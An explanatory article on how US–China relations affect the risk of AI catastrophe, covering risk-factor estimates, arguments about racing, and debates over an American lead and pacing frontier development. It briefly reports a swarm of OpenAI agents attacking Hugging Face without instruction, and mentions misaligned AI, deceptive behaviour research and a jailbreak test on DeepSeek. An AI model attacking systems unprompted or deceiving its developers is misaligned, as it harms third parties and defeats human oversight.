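# US–China Relations and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

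## How relations between states can raise or lower AI risk

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments compete over trade, technology, military power and the status of Taiwan. Researchers, officials and company executives disagree about whether relations between the two countries affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some give priority to calmer relations, and others to a decisive American lead. A third group would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and a fourth thinks that companies drive the competition while governments mostly follow. Each view needs some explanation of how relations between states affect what happens in AI laboratories and military command posts.

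AI could lead to catastrophe by several pathways. One is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The suspected cause is usually misalignment: a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The worry grows with the capability of the system, so it attaches above all to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. (The second word has lately become ambiguous. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

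Another pathway is military escalation, in which AI in weapons, intelligence analysis or command systems could turn a dispute into a war, or a limited war into a nuclear one. Deliberate misuse includes terrorists designing a pathogen with a model's help and governments using AI to crush dissent. Accidents are unintended failures that stop short of a general loss of control, such as when a faulty system shuts down a power grid or falsely reports incoming missiles.

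These pathways overlap, since an accident in a military system can start an escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a shorter list of pathways (escalation between great powers, catastrophic terrorism, and loss of control). It names five conditions that affect more than one of them: the quality of available information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened the great powers feel, how widely AI capabilities have spread, and the erosion of norms. Hostility between two great powers directly affects how threatened they feel, and plausibly affects information and decision time as well.

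### Risk factors and security factors

A bad relationship between governments can make a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, so it is a risk factor rather than a pathway. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020) as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, without necessarily being one. A security factor lowers that probability. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) counts anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe as a risk factor, and gives great-power war as the common example. Both terms apply equally well to less severe catastrophes, such as an event that kills tens of millions of people but leaves humanity's long-term potential intact.

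Ord borrowed the idea from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease sort ill health by cause, into cancer, heart attacks and so on, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, and it contributes to many. Ord measures a risk factor in the same way, by how far total risk would fall if the factor moved from its present level to its best:

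contribution = P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its best level)

Ord guessed that avoiding great-power war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, possibly more than all natural risks combined. He put the risk from misaligned AI alone at one in ten. These are one philosopher's considered guesses, and the calculation is even harder for relations short of war, because it isn't obvious what the best relations would look like.

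Some invented numbers can illustrate the measure. Suppose that three independent pathways to catastrophe carry chances of 4%, 3% and 2% while relations are tense. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 91.3%, which leaves an 8.7% chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose also that calm relations would cut the three chances to 3%, 1.5% and 1%. The chance of avoiding all three would then be 0.97 × 0.985 × 0.99, or 94.6%, and total risk would be 5.4%. Tension therefore adds 3.3 percentage points of risk. A programme that eliminated the 3% pathway but left relations tense would reduce total risk by only 2.8 points. Modest reductions across every pathway can therefore lower total risk more than eliminating one pathway, which is why it can be worth working on a risk factor such as tense relations.

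Real pathways are not independent, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that this can make estimates of the total risk too low or too high. Treating pathways separately understates the total when they reinforce one another, and an analyst may count the same danger more than once when several of them share a cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities.

### From great-power conflict to catastrophe

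In 2022 Stephen Clare, who had researched the subject for the donor-advice organisation Founders Pledge, tried to quantify great-power conflict as a risk factor. He counted the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers and described three routes to catastrophe. First, tension could make other dangers worse even if the powers never fight. Second, a war could itself cause the catastrophe, through nuclear weapons or weapons that do not exist yet. Third, after a war, the victor could permanently impose its values on the world, or a weakened humanity could meet another disaster before it recovers.

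Clare estimated that by 2100 there is about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers, about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 0.1% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war. He put the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1–2%.

More than 99% of that last figure comes from future weapons. Clare gave the other paths low probabilities. He thought a severe nuclear winter after a US–Russian exchange was about 5% likely, and he put the chance of a permanent lock-in of the victor's values at 1 in 10,000 even if a war occurred (1% for a global totalitarian takeover, multiplied by 1% for it lasting forever).

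The branch for future weapons has three steps. Clare thought it more likely than not that someone will invent transformative new weapons this century. He put the chance of their use at 5–30% without a great-power war and 30–70% with one. If they were used, he estimated a 0.1–15% chance of existential catastrophe without a war and 0.5–25% with one. Multiplying the ends of the wartime ranges gives results from under 0.1% to over 17%, so the 1–2% estimate depends on very uncertain inputs. Clare acknowledged this, and expected more research to change some of his probabilities by a factor of ten. He left open how much of the danger comes from AI rather than from biological or other weapons.

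His later figures appear in a profile for a careers-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. There he gives about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050, and between 0.05% and 2% for an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. The first number looks like the old 35% and is in fact a good deal gloomier, because it covers roughly thirty years where the old one covered nearly eighty. Spread evenly, the 2022 estimate implies an annual risk of about 0.55% and the later one about 1.3%. (The two descriptions of the event differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.)

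The historical record gives some support to estimates of this size. Over the past 500 years, about two great-power wars have broken out per century, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in thirty years would be about 45%. Clare's estimate of one in three is lower because he allows for nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy. He makes only a modest adjustment because the peace since 1945 may reflect luck rather than a real change. Even a constant 2% annual risk would produce eighty years of peace about one time in five.

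Clare left smaller states out of his model, partly for practical reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* addresses this gap by examining whether smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from terrorism and from loss of control over AI.

### Tension without war

None of these figures covers tension without war, the route that matters most here. Clare listed it first among his three routes but left it out of his numerical model because he was too uncertain about how it works for a model to be useful. The 1–2% is an estimate for war, not for the danger that bad US–China relations add to AI development, which Clare did not estimate. Several of the academics he interviewed disliked the model because it did not capture all the dynamics of the question, and Clare added that it revealed little about the many ways a tense world differs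 from a calm one.

Hostility between states can raise AI risk in two ways. Hostile governments find it harder to coordinate against shared dangers. They also put money into risky military technology and may start racing, which means developing AI faster or less carefully than they otherwise would because a rival might get there first. Researchers use formal race models to try to work out when this happens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also argues that worse relations could obstruct coordination and intensify technological competition even without a war. It recommends pursuing whatever needs close cooperation while peace lasts.

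In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare asks readers to imagine a "tension metre" for international relations. The reading would have been low for much of the nineteenth century after Napoleon, when the European powers were mostly at peace with each other, and again just after the Soviet collapse. Clare then asks how much more worried readers would be about the coming decades if they knew the reading would be high. This question is close to Ord's measure, with tension as the factor.

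Clare's main evidence that relations between states affect risk "quite a lot" comes from the Cold War. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and agents that escaped from its research facilities killed dozens of people. False alarms were common, and leaders were more likely to read them as hostile when tension was high. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked President Kennedy whether it was a provocation.

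This is good evidence that tension between states leads them to build weapons and misread each other. It applies less clearly to AI, because private companies develop AI largely for sale, and it might advance just as fast if governments were friendly. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given almost four years after the book, Ord describes an increasingly intense AI race that began among companies, first OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and then, from 2023, the largest technology firms.

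Hostility between states has disrupted cooperation on other global risks. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan. The same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A shared emergency does not reliably bring rivals together either. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, but he concluded from Covid-19 that such unity lasts a few months before the old national and political divisions return. If he is right, governments that waited for an AI disaster before cooperating would have only a short time to agree.

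Clare also gave reasons why tension might lower risk. Frightened states invest in defences, and some defences protect against accidents as well as attacks. If the accidents they prevent would have done more harm than the attacks that succeed, tension makes the world safer. Divided states also adopt different policies, so one mistake does not spread everywhere. Clare suggested that Covid-19 could have gone worse if every country had copied the policy of a country like the United States. Finally, a government that cares more than its rivals about the long-term future might disarm to reduce tension, but if war came anyway, a worse power would be more likely to win.

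In the invented example, suppose that calm relations lead both powers to adopt the same flawed safety rule, and that this raises the first pathway from 4% to 7% while the other two fall to 1.5% and 1% as before. Total risk would then be 9.3%, compared with 8.7% under tension, so calm relations would be a risk factor. Clare did not claim to know with any confidence whether tension raises or lowers risk overall, though by the time of the profile he leaned clearly towards seeing it as a danger. None of his reasons for thinking tension might lower risk is specific to AI. The policy-diversity argument looks weakest for loss of control, because one developer's failure could harm every country, whatever its own rules.

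### The United States and China since 2022

By Clare's measure, the relationship has moved in both directions. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. It tightened the rules in later years, while Beijing limited exports of critical minerals. A tariff war in 2025 ended in a truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, that October. They met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has reason to strike first or to fear that the other will. But the wording came from China, and Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reads it as describing politics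 and economics as much as the military balance. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. The Washington summit of 23–25 September repeated the phrase and added "respect" to "fairness and reciprocity" in its terms, according to People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides also agreed to set up an incident channel for warnings about AI and extended the trade truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, though CBS News reported no major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*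 (2026). Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips. Beijing had threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

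## The case that calmer relations lower every kind of AI risk

Those who put calmer relations first argue that when governments are hostile, each expects the other to use a lead in AI against it, so each cares more about winning. Both then hurry, which leaves their developers less time to make one system safe before building the next and raises the risk of losing control. Tension also makes accidents look like attacks, as it did in the Cold War, so a software failure could become a military crisis. Hostile governments also find it harder to agree on how to handle shared dangers. If this argument is right, better relations would reduce all of these risks.

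The argument about haste fails if companies would hurry just as much without any rivalry between states. The arguments about misread accidents and blocked agreements don't depend on the one about haste, so a reader could reject that one and still think that calmer relations make the world safer.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest recent version of the case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that if a country races to superintelligence, a rival could overtake it, the race could trigger a war, and people could lose control of the winning system.

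The simplest risk is that China will overtake the United States in a race that at most one side can win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, so Washington could provoke a race and then lose it.

War could come about in several ways. AI capabilities are much harder to measure than stocks of planes and missiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its computer systems. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that saw itself falling behind might start a preventive war before its rival grew stronger.

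Rendall and colleagues are cautious about that last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end a rival's AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They also point out that disbelief in superintelligence makes preventive war less likely but may lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

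A race would make misalignment more likely by leaving less time for alignment research and drawing money and people away from it. It would also encourage secrecy and make joint research harder. Even careful developers may disagree about which systems are safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Hostility also gives governments a motive to gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who favour deterring bids for AI dominance, that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The warning draws a parallel with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed a preference for risking nuclear war over defeat.

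The earlier paper *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and such a powerful system would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals failed to grasp the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if the race stayed close enough that rivals still hoped to win. The paper also warns of concentrated power, which takes the place of being overtaken in the later paper's list of dangers. Whoever controlled the system could dominate the country that built it, which for the United States could mean the end of liberal democracy.

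This argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage, and weaker against those who expect gradual progress and want an ordinary technological lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues recommend a fairly modest policy. The United States should work on AI safety alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China into a race. They think international limits on development would be hard to achieve, because they would need intrusive monitoring and might not last, since better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Joint safety research might succeed even if such limits fail, and governments could begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. Washington should also share what its own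 researchers discover, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The precedent is from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But if enemies can share safety techniques, the United States does not have to wait for calmer relations before doing so, though sharing may help to bring them about.

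### Whether racing serves the country that races

Two of the same authors had already argued from national self-interest alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin by granting much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and that it would let its owner dominate every rival. They then list five possible catastrophes, each of which would kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

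- misaligned AI takes power;
- a person or group uses obedient AI to take power;
- a state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- one disruption after another wears society down until it collapses;
- people gradually hand decisions to well-behaved systems until they no longer control anything important.

Solving alignment would remove only the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Addressing the other four risks requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which a government cannot speed up at will.

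Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so faster progress also makes AI safer sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. AI systems could do some of the safety research themselves, but in an intense race developers would use them mostly to make systems more capable. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if a developer that finds a problem can't stop without falling too far behind.

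The paper sums up the strategic situation in payoffs, which change as the argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 each | racer 4, other 0 | 2 each |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 each | racer 4, other 0 | 1 each |
| A lead may not bring dominance | 3 each | racer 3, other 0 | 1 each |
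| Cooperation and deterrence can lower the risks | 5 each | racer 3, other 0 | 1 each |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing gives a better outcome whatever the rival does. The bottom row is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side does best by matching the other. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. On the bottom row's numbers, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so the government should hold back if p is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, so this threshold is an illustration. Relations could matter in a stag hunt because a government's best choice can depend on how much it trusts its rival, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the best choice regardless of trust.

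In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices earn 3; if the rival races, racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0. Only the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, makes holding back the better response to a rival that holds back. Much therefore depends on whether cooperation can work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely that is. They also set aside a possibility that would strengthen their case, that a race between two powers would be worse than letting a rival win. RAND's *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reaches a gloomier result with a formal model, in which incentives continue to favour acceleration.

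Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think that case is unrealistic. A country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one.

### Four meanings of good relations

"Good relations" can mean that two countries are not at war, that their officials can reach each other and believe what they hear, that each feels less threatened by the other's gains, or that they work together on a shared problem. These conditions can exist separately. The Cold War powers remained deeply hostile, yet they avoided direct war and kept proxy conflicts from escalating. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes their success with proxy conflicts to direct communication, having hours to make decisions, some slack between patrons and their proxies, and red lines on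 nuclear weapons that both sides recognised.

The United States and China have recently improved communication, but it is less clear that they have reduced hostility. In September they agreed to hold regular talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (2026). He expected the talks to cover misunderstandings, methods for testing advanced models and warnings of serious incidents. He later said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

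The risk of military escalation depends most on whether the two governments can communicate in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could speed up military decisions so much that a hotline call would come too late. Lower hostility also helps, because a leader still has to decide whether to believe the caller. Timely communication and lower hostility matter in the same way when an accident looks like an attack. An accident that stays inside one country has more to do with haste, so a hotline would do little to prevent it.

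Reducing the risk of losing control of AI takes more than peace and regular talks, because two countries can have both and still race. If rivalry is what makes developers hurry, hostility has to fall before they slow down, and any limit that binds both countries needs active cooperation. One government can share a safety technique without the other's cooperation, simply by publishing it.

Terrorists could misuse whichever country's models have the weaker safeguards, so keeping dangerous capabilities from them takes cooperation between governments. The claim that calmer relations lower every kind of AI risk is weakest for another kind of misuse, a government using AI to crush dissent at home. None of the four conditions reliably stops this, and a friendly foreign government may prefer not to complain.

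### Does AI cause the tension?

80,000 Hours notes that AI may itself worsen US–China tension. Governments that expect an advantage from powerful AI seem to have a reason to race for it, and racing makes relations worse. If AI affected relations but relations did not affect AI risk, more capable AI would cause both the tension and the danger, and diplomacy would not reduce either for long.

Defenders can accept that tension and racing each increase the other, because a reduction in either then leads to further reductions in both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that diplomacy lowers tension by 10 points, that each point less of tension reduces racing by half a point, and that each point less of racing lowers tension by a further 0.4 points. Racing falls by 5 points, which lowers tension by another 2, and so on, until tension has fallen by 12.5 points in total. The same loop can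 also amplify setbacks, and a sudden leap in one country's AI could undo a year of diplomacy. The defenders' reply therefore works only if relations respond to what leaders choose to do. That is plausible, but neither Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nor Rendall and colleagues measure how strongly they respond.

### What calm might cost

Friendlier governments might share more technology, including technology that makes AI more dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) describes four risks of joint safety research. It could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a malicious participant a chance to do harm. Defenders of cooperation answer that governments can choose what to share, and the permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons,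 shows that a state can share a safeguard without sharing the weapon. This separation is harder with AI, because a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. The defenders' answer is more convincing for incident reports and tests of dangerous abilities than for techniques that change how a model behaves.

Another objection is that calmer relations might slow AI development and so prolong the uncertainty before AGI arrives. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from this long period of uncertainty, when governments are prone to miscalculate. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, holds that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners. Governments could reduce the uncertainty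 by communicating, without speeding up development, and the difficulty of measuring AI that Rendall and colleagues describe would persist after AGI arrived. Even if Kreps is right about miscalculation between states, a faster arrival would leave less time to prevent a loss of control.

Two friendly governments could also make the same mistake together, as Clare feared they might with other policies. Rendall and colleagues give a similar warning that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made people trust deterrence. A joint safety test with a hidden flaw could also make both governments complacent.

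Defenders can reply that separate judgements give little protection when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a system is dangerous, and five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all obey a shared test with the same 10% error rate, the chance is only 10%. The shared test would be worse than separate judgements only if agreement made errors more than four times as likely. Governments could also keep some of the benefit of disagreement by giving each country's evaluators a veto. Both would then have to err before anyone released the system, and if their errors were independent, the chance would be 1%. But each government would have to let the other block its most advanced AI, which takes far more cooperation than Washington and Beijing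 have agreed to so far.

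## The case for keeping a decisive American lead

Supporters of a large American lead also fear a close race, and they want to avoid one by widening the gap. An American laboratory that is a month ahead of its Chinese rivals risks losing first place if it stops to test a model, but one that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be well ahead. Supporters also want the lead to prevent an authoritarian state from gaining decisive power, and to let democracies bargain with Beijing from strength.

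*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the fullest recent statement of this case. It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. According to the paper, a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set the rules. It would also keep the strongest systems from the Chinese Communist Party, which could use them to automate repression that now depends on human enforcers.

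Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the leading 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When a US government centre tested a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain from policies that hold them back, though it did not run the jailbreak test.

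### Aschenbrenner, the Commission and the Treasury

The argument reached a wide audience in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI. He thought AGI could arrive by 2027 and wrote that the free world's "very survival" was at stake (Kannegieter, 2024). Kannegieter questions the assumptions behind the 2027 date. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman, militarily decisive systems would follow about a year later. If China built them first, he argued, it might establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

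Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. He thought aligning superhuman systems was hard but probably possible, and that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one or two months would not. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compares the essay with later events and concludes that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened its case for optimism about safety. If alignment is harder than Aschenbrenner thought, the lead he wanted may be too short.

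In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this as evidence that a race narrative had taken hold. A programme dedicated to racing would have no obvious reason to stop and test what it had built, so the recommendation fits Aschenbrenner's argument about power better than his argument about safety.

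The Trump administration also talks mainly about power and defence. On 20 November 2026, just back from the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, estimated the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If so, the US has no months of its lead to give up for testing, which is awkward for anyone who wants the lead for safety.

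### What Amodei kept and what he changed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried for two years to serve both purposes. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Its members would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share its benefits with countries that joined, until even their rivals found it better to stop competing.

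In February 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk that he wanted export controls to preserve a two-year American lead, and wanted to use part of that time to work on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. If the two countries were even at every stage, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. He had seen little Chinese interest in American safety proposals, and thought only truly convincing evidence of a danger to civilisation would change that.

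In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* revived the entente as a "global coalition". It compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend each other, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Any country that met these standards could eventually join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objected that this is Cold War logic, because democracies would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

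Three months later, Amodei (2026) changed his mind about speed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

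Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then moves to limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally to an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The entente had offered Beijing benefits for dropping out of the competition, but some of these agreements would limit both sides. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wanted to restrict China's access to chips and prevent the theft and copying of American models.

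In his second *Pacing the Frontier* essay, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, which makes this objection to a pause weaker.

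### How much time the lead could buy

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch dates models by public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do, so ChinaTalk's article adds about two months to the American lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

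These are averages, and the gap varies by skill. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese laboratories are closest in agentic coding, in which a model carries out software work largely on its own. A small gap there is concerning because the same skill helps a model build its successor or break into computer systems.

If China's pace does not change, American laboratories can gain time for safety work by slowing down, but no more than the length of their lead before China catches up. If they have a seven-month lead and drop to half speed, the gap closes after 14 months, in which they make seven months' worth of normal progress. They have then gained seven months and lost their lead. At three-quarters speed the gap takes 28 months to close, and the gain is again seven months. The United States therefore could not gain Amodei's extra year or two on its own at the present gap. Even the 12-to-24-month lead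 that Anthropic hopes to secure would be enough only if American laboratories used up all or most of it.

But China's pace would probably change. The same article compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. One way they do this is through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half. If that is right, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy when American ones slowed down.

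The same estimate suggests that using less computing power would shorten the lead by less than one might expect. If each of the four doublings in a sixteenfold advantage is worth the same amount of time, halving American computing power would shorten a seven-month lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk's article concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but not all of it, and that longer testing before release might not shorten it at all. But delaying release does not slow companies' internal development, so it does much less to prevent a loss of control inside the laboratory. The estimate for distillation also rests on little evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments.

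If AI sharply speeds up AI research, a lead of the same number of months will give the leader much more power but no more time. Aschenbrenner forecasts about a year between AGI and vastly superhuman systems. On that timeline, a country seven months ahead might have an overwhelming military advantage, but it would still have only seven months to work on alignment before its rival caught up.

### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

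The best evidence that a lead can improve safety comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Early access gave defenders a head start, and their repairs will remain in place whoever builds the next model. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

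The case for a lead is harder to make for loss of control. A careful American laboratory might build a powerful system safely, and a less careful Chinese laboratory might build an equally powerful one seven months later. The American lead would then have only delayed the danger. To prevent it, the leader would have to share its safety methods, persuade the follower to adopt limits, or use its own systems to contain whatever the follower built. Anthropic favours talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best from a position of strength.

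Companies have so far accepted delays of weeks or a few months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and protect it from theft. If Anthropic really lost six weeks, that is about a fifth of the gap with China. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks, then released its Astra model although testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

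One reason for such short delays is that American companies are competing with each other as well as with China. According to Amodei, American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for half a year would therefore fall behind its American competitors, even if it were still level with the best Chinese laboratory. To turn the national lead into time for safety work, the companies need a law or an agreement that binds them all.

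Amodei's proposed waiting period would use up some of the American lead. Two waits of 60 to 90 days add up to four to six months, which is most of the present gap, although the real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working without the new model. The obstacle is that the government would have to accept a smaller lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has said the United States cannot afford to lose its lead.

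### How China might respond

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The first signs were discouraging. China's state-run Global Times called the pacing plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei was asking his own country both to slow down and to widen its lead, and Beijing can see the tighter chip controls much more easily than the restraint. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects more broadly that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner feared more likely.

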